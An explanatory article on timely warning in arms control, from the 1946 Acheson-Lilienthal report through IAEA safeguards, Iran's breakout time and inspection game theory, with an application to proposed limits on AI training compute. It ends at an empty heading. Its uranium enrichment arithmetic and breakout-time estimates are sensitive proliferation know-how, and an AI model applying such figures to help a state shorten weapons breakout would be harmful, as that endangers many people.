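# Timely warning in arms control and in agreements to limit AI training

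## What timely warning means

Timely warning, in arms control, is notice of a violation that reaches the other parties to an agreement while they can still deny the violator its advantage. In these agreements, rivals promise to limit or give up certain weapons, and each has reason to fear that another will cheat. A party can accept limits without trusting its rival if it expects to learn of cheating early enough to protect itself. If it expects to learn too late, it has a motive to stay out of the agreement or to cheat first. Physicists and officials worked out the idea of timely warning for nuclear weapons, and researchers have since applied it to a newer proposal for an international agreement to limit the computing power used to train artificial intelligence (AI) models.

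### The danger signals of 1946

In January 1946, the US Secretary of State set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study the international control of atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants, including David Lilienthal as chair and Robert Oppenheimer. Their March report, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), included "unambiguous and reliable danger signals" among the requirements for any workable plan. If a nation took steps towards atomic war, these signals had to come early enough for other nations to act, alone or together.

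The consultants first tried to rely on inspection for timely warning, but gave up on it. Atomic power and atomic bombs share most of their raw materials and plants, so an inspector at a national facility would have to judge what its owners intended. Inspection would also take many people; one estimate was 300 inspectors for a single uranium enrichment plant. Barnard and colleagues proposed instead that an international authority own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants itself. Any uranium mine or dangerous reactor in national hands would then be a danger signal in itself, because, in their words, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal."

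That rule made a violation quick to recognise, and other parts of the plan delayed any military gain from it. The authority would keep stockpiles small, hold material in forms unsuited to bombs where it could, and spread its plants among many countries. A government could still seize the plants on its own soil, and the consultants admitted that any guard would be little more than a token. But everyone would know of a seizure at once, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as the document came to be called, estimated that the government would then need "a year or more" to produce a militarily important number of weapons. Meanwhile, other nations could turn to similar plants of their own. The United States took a revised version of the plan to the United Nations later in 1946, but the Soviet Union opposed it and it never took effect.

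### Warning, prevention and proof

Warning gives a party time to respond to a violation but does not prevent it. Prevention is the purpose of locks, guards and export controls. A party can have excellent warning of a violation that it had no means of preventing, as with the seized plants of 1946.

A warning is also not proof. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* distinguishes monitoring, which gathers data, from verification, which involves a political judgement about whether a party is complying. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 briefing for the US Congress, divides the work into more stages. Satellites and inspectors collect data, analysts sort and compare it, political leaders evaluate the analysts' findings, and the two governments then try to resolve the matter. Some uncertainty remains after every stage.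 Podvig and Woolf (2019) likewise write in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that compliance assessments are almost always a matter of judgement.

A long time can pass between suspecting a violation and formally finding one. In a 2024 paper on verifying arms control in space, Michael Gleason of the Aerospace Corporation writes that the United States raised concerns with Russia about the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in May 2013 and found a violation fourteen months later, in July 2014. A government that treats the first credible suspicion as a warning can use this time to ask for a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspect site) or prepare its own countermeasures instead of waiting for a formal finding, but it risks acting on a false alarm.

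The phrase "timely warning" entered US law in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The law concerns reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel and so gives a state material it could use in a bomb. Before the United States approves the reprocessing of fuel it controls, the Secretary of Energy must judge that approval will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. The Secretary must give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the other state could make an explosive device from the material.

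Greenberg's *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard* (2019) contrasts this test with the "timely detection" sought by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* traces that objective to the agency's basic safeguards document. Detection counts as timely if it happens within the period a state needs to convert the diverted material. An inspector who discovers the loss on the last day of that period has met the goal, even though no time is left to respond. Timely warning is stricter because it requires enough time for a response.

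Officials in Washington soon disagreed about which factors belong in the judgement. Leonard Weiss, an aide to the law's sponsor Senator John Glenn, held that it was essentially technical. The Reagan administration, defending a 1987 agreement that gave Japan long-term consent to reprocess, also considered political and trade indicators. In effect, it counted confidence in Japan as part of the warning. Greenberg, a critic of such consents, objects that the law already requires a general finding on proliferation risk, so a warning test that repeats the same political factors adds nothing. The objection is even stronger for agreements between rivals, who want warning because they lack confidence in each other. The General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, also doubted in 1988 that anyone could vouch for conversion times and safeguards thirty years ahead. The Senate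 let the Japanese agreement stand, but the auditors were right that a warning that is timely today may not stay so, because technology can shorten the time a violator needs.

### The chain of delays

Between the start of a violation and an effective answer to it, several things have to happen, and each takes time:

1. The violation produces a signal that outsiders could observe.
2. Someone notices the signal.
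3. Analysts confirm that it means what it seems to mean.
4. Whoever has the finding tells the other parties.
5. Those parties decide what to do.
6. Their response takes effect.

Call the six delays *s*, *n*, *c*, *t*, *d* and *r*. On the other side stands the breakout time, *B*, which runs from the start of the violation until it yields the advantage the violator sought. (Breakout means leaving an agreement's limits, secretly or openly, to gain an advantage before others respond.) Warning is timely if

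*s* + *n* + *c* + *t* + *d* + *r* < *B*

The first two terms together are the detection delay, the time until another party first notices. Moving the other four across the inequality gives the response window, the longest detection delay that still leaves time to respond:

*s* + *n* < *B* − (*c* + *t* + *d* + *r*)

In an invented example, a state starts building a secret weapons plant that will give it what it wants in 12 months. In case A, satellite images show the digging after three months. In case B, the builders hide it for six months.

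| Delay | Case A (months) | Case B (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Signal appears | 3 | 6 |
| Someone notices | 1 | 1 |
| Analysts confirm | 2 | 2 |
| Other parties hear | 1 | 1 |
| They decide | 1 | 1 |
| Response takes effect | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **10** | **13** |
| **Breakout time** | **12** | **12** |

The last four delays add up to six months in both cases, which leaves a response window of six months. In case A the detection delay is four months, so the response takes effect with two months to spare. In case B the detection delay is seven months, so the other parties find the plant five months before it delivers anything, which is one month too late. If the builders in case A learned to finish in nine months instead of 12, the response window would shrink to three months, and the same monitoring, with its four-month detection delay, would be too slow.

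Better satellites shorten only the early terms. A government can save time on the decision by settling beforehand how it will respond to a given signal, which may cost less than better satellites. The last term is easy to underrate. The Congressional Research Service lists the possible responses to a violation: raising it with the other side, changing one's own forces to register an objection or offset the gain, and, in the extreme case, leaving the treaty. Even a prompt protest does not complete the chain if it changes nothing in practice.

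The sum is a simplification. Steps can overlap, since a government can prepare its response while analysts are still checking the finding. If a party breaks out openly, the detection delay is close to zero. Nobody knows the delays exactly, so a party with a lot to lose will want to add up high estimates of the delays rather than average ones.

### Effective rather than perfect verification

No monitoring system finds everything. The preface to *Verification* (Krass 1985) calls total certainty unobtainable and raises the question of what scale of evasion would matter militarily. US governments have generally used a standard they call effective verification. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has deemed a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. This is the same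 inequality as before, but applied only to violations large enough to matter militarily.

Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, explained the reasoning in December 1987, a week after the signing of the INF Treaty, which banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988) contains his address. Nitze conceded that the Soviet Union might hide a missile somewhere on its territory. Only inspections at any time and in any place, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of a guarantee against that, and the American government did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right in the United States. But he argued that the Soviet army could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the United States detecting it, and that missiles without testing,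 trained troops or bases were not a usable force. In Senate testimony the next year, which Podvig and Woolf quote, he said he had "high confidence, not perfect confidence".

A perfect standard would have ruled out the treaty over a single missile hidden in a barn. The effective standard tolerates that missile and focuses on whatever would make it a threat. States can still pursue small violations under the effective standard. In the early 1980s the United States detected a Soviet early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty on missile defences forbade it. Podvig and Woolf consider the radar's military significance questionable and see no specific step that the United States had to take to deny the Soviet Union a benefit. The United States pursued the matter anyway because the radar raised doubts about Soviet compliance elsewhere.

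In January 2023, by contrast, the United States found Russia in violation of New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. According to Gleason, it also judged that the violations created no strategic imbalance. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a critic of Russia's treaty record, notes that the United States kept observing the treaty's limits until they expired in February 2026.

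The word "significant" is the weak spot, because somebody has to decide how much cheating matters. Opponents of a treaty will count smaller violations as significant than its supporters will. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, for example, said that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant.

### What an agreement on AI training would limit

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots and software agents is a very large file of numbers. Its developer starts with numbers that do nothing useful, runs text or tasks through the model, and has computers adjust the numbers repeatedly until the results improve. The computation that produces or improves a model this way is a training run. The usual measure of its size is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Large runs take so many that people write the totals as powers of ten, so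 10²⁵ FLOP means a one followed by 25 zeros.

AI training runs on specialised chips in data centres. Chips differ in speed, so analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. A newer chip that does the work of three H100s counts as three. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP, or the amount of capacity, above which an agreement's duties or bans apply. Negotiators might require states to report training runs above one threshold and forbid runs above a higher one. Published proposals differ on the numbers.

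Capacity and FLOP together determine how long a run takes. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 29 days on 10,000 chips, or three days on 100,000 if the work divided evenly. The more chips a state already holds, the shorter its breakout time from a limit on training, just as a larger stock of plutonium shortens its breakout time from a nuclear treaty.

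Large runs became a candidate for limits partly because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. Advocates of limits fear that a much larger run could produce a system that its developers cannot control, or one that gives a single state a decisive advantage. The other reason is that large runs are more practical to limit than code, which is easy to copy and hide. A large run needs thousands of advanced chips, which few companies can make, and a building with the power supply of a town. Barnard and colleagues had a similar reason for hope in 1946. The bomb required uranium, and they thought control would have been vastly harder if a common material such as clay or iron had worked.

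The comparison with nuclear controls has limits. Chips that can train a forbidden model can also forecast the weather, much as a reactor could be used for power or bombs, and many owners have them legally. A compute threshold follows the 1946 approach by making any training run above a set size a violation, whatever its purpose. But Barnard and colleagues also warned that the line between safe and dangerous activities would shift. In AI it shifts constantly, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer FLOP.

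Arms control and limits on AI training also differ in what counts as a significant violation. Nitze could tolerate a few hidden missiles because a usable force needed tests, crews and bases, all of them visible. A finished model is a file, and although using it widely still takes a lot of chips, one completed training run might give the violator most of what it wanted. After that first significant violation, there might be no further chance to catch one.

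## How long a nuclear violator would need

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and accounts, known as nuclear safeguards, to check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. No one has estimated breakout times for longer than the IAEA. A bomb needs either plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235 (U-235). Producing either takes plants that are hard to hide, while much of the remaining work fits in a workshop. The agency therefore estimates how much material a bomb takes and how fast a state could turn that amount into bomb parts.

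### Quantities, conversion times and goals

The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material with which the agency cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb, allowing for losses in processing. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For uranium, it depends on enrichment, the process that raises the share of U-235 from the 0.7 per cent found in nature. The agency counts uranium as highly enriched when that share is 20 per cent or more.

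Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn a given material into finished metal parts for a bomb, not counting the time needed to transport the material or assemble the bomb. The agency assumes that the state has already prepared everything else: the workshops exist, technicians have rehearsed with substitute metals, and the non-nuclear parts have passed their tests.

Conversion times in turn guide the timeliness goals, which determine how often inspectors check that nobody has removed a significant quantity at one go.

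| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of U-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same in unused compounds, such as oxides or fresh reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same inside used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent U-235 | 75 kg of U-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

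The first two columns of figures come from the 2022 glossary, and the goals come from the IAEA's 2001 edition, which has the same quantities and conversion times. The one-month goal for highly enriched uranium was still in use in July 2025, when the agency reminded Iran of it, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The 2001 edition allows longer goals for a state where the agency has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

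According to the same edition, the time to detection should roughly match the conversion time, but for plutonium and highly enriched uranium the detection goal is longer. A state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish making weapon parts within ten days, and the inspectors might not return until day 30. For used fuel and low-enriched uranium, the detection goal equals the longest conversion time in the range, so a faster violator could finish before being detected.

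In a 2005 paper for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, Thomas Cochran tested the conversion time of 7–10 days against the Hiroshima bomb. He estimated that Los Alamos made the bomb's last uranium parts in nine days or less in July 1945. He found the conversion time reasonable but the one-month goal "puzzling". He thought that even a month was too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a state, and that ten days would not be enough for the agency's staff to write a report and its board to pass it to the UN Security Council. He added that inspectors came less often than the goals required because money was short and member states resisted.

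Cochran also thinks the significant quantities are too large. He and his colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed cutting those for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth of their current size. They estimated that even a state with little technical skill could make a 20-kiloton bomb from 6 kg of plutonium. Just below the 20 per cent line, 375 kg of enriched uranium counts as one significant quantity, but Cochran calculates that enriching it further would yield enough material for about three bombs. The conversion times are cautious, however, because few states would have rehearsed every step before taking the material.

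### Materials that leave no time to respond

Albert Wohlstetter, an American strategist, argued in *Spreading the bomb without quite breaking the rules* (1976) that a state could get very close to a bomb legally. Nuclear agreements did not cover bomb design or non-nuclear components, and they let states hold material usable in a bomb. Each step toward a bomb that a state can take lawfully shortens its breakout time. If a government can lawfully store separated plutonium (plutonium already extracted from used fuel), its first violation may come only days before its first bomb.

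In *Is the IAEA's Safeguards Strategic Plan Sufficient?*, Victor Gilinsky, a former US nuclear regulator, and Henry Sokolski, who heads the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, reserve the word "safeguarding" for inspection that reveals a diversion early enough for others to prevent a bomb. They count later detection as only monitoring. They would have the IAEA keep inspecting enrichment and reprocessing plants but admit that it cannot safeguard them. A teaching deck by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) puts the time needed to turn weapons-usable material into a bomb at hours or days, which is shorter than the IAEA's own figures. NPPP (2016), a nuclear proliferation project at the University of Texas, likewise concludes that safeguards "cannot come close" to timely warning of the diversion of one bomb's worth of material.

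More frequent visits would not solve the problem at a reprocessing plant, because plutonium there moves through pipes and tanks as a liquid and nobody can measure it exactly. Cochran puts the unexplained difference between the recorded and measured amounts at 0.5 to 1 per cent of the plutonium that passes through. A pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of used fuel a year extracts about 800 kg of plutonium, so the uncertainty is 4–8 kg a year, up to a full significant quantity. Some commercial plants are ten times larger, and a state could remove a bomb's worth from one of them in about a month without the accounts showing it.

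Safeguards officials reply that inspectors do not have to wait for material to go missing. The IAEA now maps every plausible route a state could take to obtain bomb material and looks for signs of each step, including secret plants and workshops. It also requires earlier notice of new nuclear plants. States originally had to describe a plant about 180 days before material arrived, but the modified rules require a first description as soon as the state decides to build. Since 1995, inspectors have also wiped surfaces in enrichment plants and analysed the dust. Marvin Miller, whose review Cochran quotes at length, considers this a significant deterrent to making highly enriched uranium in a declared plant, because some particles nearly always escape and the analysis is very precise.

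This reply is strongest for a state that still has a lot to build. It is weaker for one that already holds the material, because the remaining steps are few and small. The agency also cannot count on finding the preparations. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* reports that the agency's own director of safeguards has conceded that even its widened inspection rights would not guarantee that it would discover all secret activities. Gilinsky and Sokolski are right, by the agency's own numbers, about separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium in a well-prepared state.

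The same numbers are why the timely-warning test in the US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 caused such a dispute. Conversion takes one to three months while the plutonium is still in used fuel, and a state with no reprocessing plant must build one first. Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimated that a crude plant would take four to six months to build and would yield 10 kg of plutonium about a week after startup. Once the fuel has been reprocessed, conversion takes only one to three weeks.

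If the test is purely technical, as Leonard Weiss held, it nearly forbids approval, because a warning can hardly come well before something that takes a week. The Reagan administration could approve reprocessing in Japan only by also weighing other factors. The phrase "foremost consideration" leaves some room for that, since "foremost" does not mean "only". But the test was meant to measure the time available for a warning, which reprocessing cuts from months to weeks while confidence in the government stays the same.

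### Iran from months to days

For a state that enriches uranium, breakout time depends on how fast its plants work and how far it has already enriched its stock. Centrifuges spin uranium gas so that the slightly lighter U-235 can be drawn off, and engineers measure their output in separative work units (SWU). Suppose a plant splits a mass *F* of feed into a mass *P* of product and a mass *W* of waste, with U-235 fractions *f*, *p* and *w*. The work required is

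SWU = *P*·*V*(*p*) + *W*·*V*(*w*) − *F*·*V*(*f*), where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

One significant quantity is 25 kg of U-235, or about 28 kg of uranium at 90 per cent, the usual weapon grade. With 0.3 per cent U-235 left in the waste, the formula gives these amounts:

| Starting material | Uranium needed (kg) | Work remaining (SWU) | Share of work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
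| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 6,060 | 5,360 | 0% |
| Enriched to 3.67% | 740 | 1,920 | 64% |
| Enriched to 20% | 126 | 510 | 90% |
| Enriched to 60% | 42 | 126 | 98% |

Enriching uranium to 60 per cent uranium-235 takes almost all the work needed to reach weapon grade, which is about 90 per cent. This is because most of the effort goes into removing the bulk of the uranium-238 at the start.

Before the 2015 deal, which limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, Iran was running about 10,000 centrifuges of its oldest type. Each did perhaps 0.9 SWU a year, for a total of 9,000. Iran also had several tonnes of low-enriched uranium, far more than the 740 kg it needed. At that rate, the required 1,920 SWU would have taken 0.21 years, or about two and a half months. The Obama administration publicly estimated two to three months.

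The deal limited Iran to 5,060 working centrifuges, or about 4,550 SWU a year, and to 203 kg of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent. That stock was about 27 per cent of what a bomb required, and Iran would have had to make up the rest from natural uranium. The work would have required about 4,400 SWU, or just under a year with those centrifuges, whereas the administration had promised at least a year. With only the centrifuge limit, breakout would have taken about five months, and with only the stockpile limit, about six.

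The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began to exceed its limits the next year and started enriching uranium to 60 per cent in 2021. The IAEA estimates that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025 (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). Enriched further, 42 kg of 60 per cent uranium is enough for one bomb. Even the 5,060 old centrifuges that the deal allowed would have needed only ten days to enrich that amount to weapons grade, and by then Iran had more and better machines. American officials estimated that Iran would need one or two weeks to produce enough material for a bomb in 2024, and less than one week in 2025.

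These are estimates for a state that makes no mistakes. They leave out the time to rearrange the pipework between centrifuges, though Miller notes that a centrifuge plant reaches full output within hours of such a change.

### From weapon-grade uranium to a weapon

Building a bomb would take longer than any of these figures. Enrichment produces a gas, which Iran would have to convert into metal, shape into parts and combine with explosives and a detonation system. The agency's conversion time for a pure uranium compound is one to three weeks, which assumes that the state has already prepared everything else. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran could produce enough material for a bomb in less than two weeks and would need several more months to make the weapon. A weapon that fits on a missile would presumably take longer than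 a crude device.

Whether to measure breakout time to the production of the material or to the finished weapon depends on what the other parties could still do once the material exists. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) notes that building the weapon is hard to observe because it can be done in small or scattered laboratories, whereas plants that produce the material are large or give off detectable traces. Once a government has moved 28 kg of uranium to an unknown workshop, its rivals may have months left but not know where to send inspectors or aim a strike. A cautious rival will therefore use the shorter time. The longer one is reasonable only for a rival that trusts its spies to find the workshop or expects threats or offers to change the government's mind.

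A violator may also want more than one bomb. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent would supply about ten. The old centrifuges would have needed about three and a half months to enrich all of it to weapons grade, so even a government that insisted on having several weapons before it revealed itself would not have had to wait long.

### Iran without inspectors

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Before the attacks, inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). The IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of June, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law. An agreement signed in Cairo in September brought inspectors back to some undamaged sites, but Iran declared it void in November,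 two months after UN sanctions returned. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. In its June 2026 report, the IAEA could describe a recent inspection only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

When the agency reported again on 13 November 2026, it had been unable to check Iran's enriched uranium for 17 months, against a goal of one month. Without access, it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some, but this does not show that Iran did. The agency's board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026).

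Nobody outside Iran can now calculate its breakout time with any confidence, because both inputs to the calculation are unknown. The strikes badly damaged the main plants, but experts cited in ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) warn that Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent could still yield up to ten bombs after further processing. Since February 2021, inspectors have not seen the workshops that make centrifuges. Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the first attack. Inspectors never visited it, and the agency does not know exactly where it is.

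Suppose Iran still has 42 kg of its 60 per cent uranium and a hidden plant with 200 working centrifuges of a better type, each doing 5 SWU a year. It could produce one bomb's worth in under seven weeks, whereas the same machines would need more than five years if they started from natural uranium. Scaling down Miller's figures for a larger plant gives an area of about 100 square metres and a power draw of less than 20 kilowatts, so satellites would have little to see. A highly enriched stock therefore shortens the breakout time and can also lengthen the detection delay, because the violator needs a smaller plant.

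In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The agency asked for an inspection, and Iran refused. The images could not show what the vehicles carried. The US State Department has since offered a $20 million reward for information on Iran's nuclear work, which suggests that the US now depends heavily on informers.

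A military response would be quick by comparison. In late November 2026, the United States and Israel were considering another assault on Iran, and forces already in the region could have begun it two to four days after an order, according to CBS News' *U.S. and Israel considering new assault on Iran, sources say* (2026). But speed is little use if nobody notices the violation or knows what to hit. Strikes may have lengthened Iran's breakout time by destroying centrifuges, but they also ended the routine inspections that would have given warning of what Iran did with those that remained.

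### When concealment improves faster than detection

Breakout times and detection delays change with technology. Allison and Herzog's model uses one index for a state's ability to hide a weapons programme and another for outsiders' ability to find it. Concealment starts at 20 and grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, driven by commercial technologies such as AI and 3D printing. Detection starts at 50 and rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve it only after a crisis. The gap between the two indices determines the chance that outsiders detect a secret attempt, with a minimum of 10 per cent.

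With one secret attempt every 20 years on average, the model gives these expected numbers of undetected attempts over ten years:

| Scenario | Concealment index initially doubles in about | With ordinary detection upgrades | With early, large upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 3 years | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI | 2 years | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 |

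Better detection almost removes the risk in the slowest scenario but barely changes it in the fastest. When concealment improves quickly, upgrading detection two years earlier reduces the risk more than doubling the size of the upgrade does. If states also make more attempts when they see that hiding has become easier, the fastest scenario gives 1.44 undetected attempts with ordinary upgrades and 0.90 with large ones. Allison and Herzog conclude that in such a world, controls on the technology or efforts to reduce the desire for weapons would achieve more than better detectors.

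They chose the inputs by judgement and present the model as an aid to thinking, not a forecast. Some of the results follow almost directly from those choices. The basic model assumes one attempt every 20 years, or half an attempt per decade, and gives outsiders at least a 10 per cent chance of detecting it, so the result can never exceed 0.45 undetected attempts per decade. The fastest scenario is close to that limit. One of their sensitivity tests also looks wrong. They report that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the number of undetected attempts in the fastest scenarios, but their own formula gives a cut of only about 6 per cent.

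The model leaves out breakout time, which is its main gap for judging timely warning. It counts an attempt as either detected or undetected, so discovering a programme a week before its first bomb is ready counts as the same success as discovering it in its first month. AI that helped a state design a weapon faster could make warnings late even if outsiders still detected every attempt.

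## When early detection deters cheating

Breakout times and detection delays determine whether the other parties can stop a violation once it has begun. They also affect whether a government decides to cheat, because it has less to gain if it expects the other parties to respond quickly.

### A repeated game with a delay

Game theorists study this choice with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. If they play only once, both cheat. If they play month after month, each can make its own restraint depend on the other's, so a player that cheats now may lead the other to cheat in later months.

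Each month a player receives one of four payoffs:

- *T*, the temptation, if it cheats while the other complies
- *C* if both comply
- *P* if both have abandoned the agreement, for example for an open arms race
- *S* if it complies while the other cheats

In a prisoner's dilemma, *T* is the largest payoff, followed by *C*, *P* and *S*. Players care less about later payoffs. With a monthly discount factor *δ* of 0.95, a payoff next month counts for 95 per cent of the same payoff today. The factor reflects impatience and the chance that the government falls or the agreement ends before the payoff arrives.

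Suppose that cheating goes unanswered for *D* months, after which both sides abandon the agreement for good. *D* covers all six delays in the chain. A player that always complies receives *C* every month, which is worth *C*/(1 − *δ*) in total. A player that cheats receives *T* for *D* months and *P* from then on, which is worth

[*T*(1 − *δ*^*D*) + *P*·*δ*^*D*] / (1 − *δ*)

Complying is at least as good as cheating if

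*δ*^*D* ≥ (*T* − *C*) / (*T* − *P*)

The numerator is what a cheater gains each month before the response, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls when the response arrives.

With *T* = 5, *C* = 3 and *P* = 1, the fraction is 0.5. Since 0.95 to the power 13 is 0.513 and to the power 14 is 0.488, cooperation holds if the answer comes within 13 months. A larger prize for cheating shortens the limit quickly:

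| Payoff from cheating (*T*) | (*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *P*) | Longest delay that still deters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 13 months |
| 9 | 0.75 | 5 months |
| 21 | 0.90 | 2 months |
| 41 | 0.95 | 1 month |
| 101 | 0.98 | Less than 1 month |

Nobody can measure these payoffs for a real government, and the limit also depends heavily on patience. A government with a monthly discount factor of 0.95 is very impatient, because it values a payoff a year away at only 54 per cent of the same payoff now. At 0.99, the limit for *T* = 5 rises from 13 months to 68. The condition also requires that the agreement has no known last month. If both sides know which month is the last, nothing deters cheating in that month, so neither has a reason to hold back in the month before, and so on back to the start.

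Detection can come soon enough to deter cheating but too late to give timely warning. If a party needs six months to get a weapon, detecting the violation after 13 months is too late to stop it, but the prospect of losing a valuable agreement may still deter that party from cheating. The other parties then depend entirely on its good sense, because they have no protection if it cheats anyway.

Detection does not have to be certain either. Suppose a violator faces the same chance of discovery every month and the response follows at once. In the first example, a monthly chance of one in 19 is enough to deter, although the average violation would last 19 months. A violator cares most about the early months, so a constant risk of discovery that starts early deters it more than discovery at a fixed date in the future.

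### Why inspectors should be unpredictable

Inspectors can create such a risk by keeping the timing of their visits secret. The mathematics of this goes back to the Cold War, when negotiators discussed a ban on nuclear tests. Earthquakes and underground explosions both shake the ground, and an inspector might be able to visit the sites of only a few such events. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, worked out how best to use a fixed number of inspections over a series of events.

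The smallest version of the game has two months and one inspection. The inspected state can cheat once and sees every visit. It gains 1 if it gets away with cheating and loses 1 if the inspector comes in the month it cheats. If the inspector always comes in the same month, the state cheats in the other one and gains 1.

Now suppose the inspector visits in the first month with probability *p*, and otherwise in the second. If the state cheats in the first month, its expected gain is (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*. If it waits, it can cheat safely in the second month if the visit has already happened, so its expected gain is *p*. The inspector does best by making these two gains equal, which gives *p* = 1/3. The state's expected gain falls from 1 to 1/3 with the same number of inspections.

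*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) gives a formula for longer games. Over 12 months, with the same gain and penalty, the state's expected gain is 0.85 with one inspection, 0.55 with three and 0.18 with six. The paper also models a state that can cheat several times for different rewards, for example by stealing nuclear material in stages, where the last theft completes a bomb. The inspector would not know how many thefts had already succeeded, but the best inspection schedule does not depend on that number.

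In the 1960s the mathematician Michael Maschler added that an inspector can gain by announcing the odds of an inspection in advance and sticking to them. A state that intends to cheat cannot make a similar announcement. In von Stengel's version, the state then complies for as long as any inspections remain. In the two-month game, it would cheat only if the inspector had visited in the first month, which happens one time in three. An agreement with a fixed yearly quota of visits is therefore weakest after the last visit of the year. Negotiators could avoid this by always keeping at least one inspection available.

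In Dresher's game, the inspector either catches the violation or misses it, and the time detection takes does not matter. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) describes two ways to account for this delay. In a "critical time" game, the inspector wins by detecting the violation before a deadline, such as the IAEA's conversion time. In a "playing for time" game, the violator gains more the longer the violation goes undetected. If each undetected month is worth *g* and discovery brings a penalty *L*, a would-be violator complies when the expected detection time is shorter than *L*/*g* months.

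Suppose a thorough inspection at the end of each year catches any violation at a facility. With no other inspection, a violation can last 12 months. One extra visit on a known date in the middle of the year reduces this to six. If the inspector instead picks the date at random in the best way, the expected detection time falls to 12/*e*, or about 4.4 months. The inspector never comes in the last 4.4 months, because the yearly inspection is close. A penalty equal to five months of gains would therefore deter cheating if the extra visit is random, but not if its date is known.

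The advantage of unpredictability disappears if the violator can wait until an inspection is over before deciding whether to cheat. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) studied a game in which both sides decide step by step. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, the inspector does best in this game with fixed dates, and one visit leaves an expected detection time of half the year. When the goal is to detect cheating early, unpredictability therefore helps most with instruments and remote surveillance, which a violator cannot see at work. It helps less with visits if the violator can start cheating the day after one.

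Inspectors also miss some violations. When the one extra visit can take place only at the end of the first, second or third quarter, the expected detection time is 5.5 months if inspectors miss nothing and eight months if they miss half of all violations.

The calculation also depends on what cheating is worth to each state, so the same chance of detection may deter one state but not another. Avenhaus and Krieger recall that IAEA administrators wanted to set detection probabilities without considering these differences. Carl Bennett, an American statistician, said they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem."

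Inspections raise the chance of detection and can also make cheating less profitable. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) accounts for both effects. A state that fears challenge inspections may have to keep its secret plant small or stop work often. In the repeated game, this lowers *T*, so the other parties can take longer to detect cheating and still deter it.

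### Faster but noisier information

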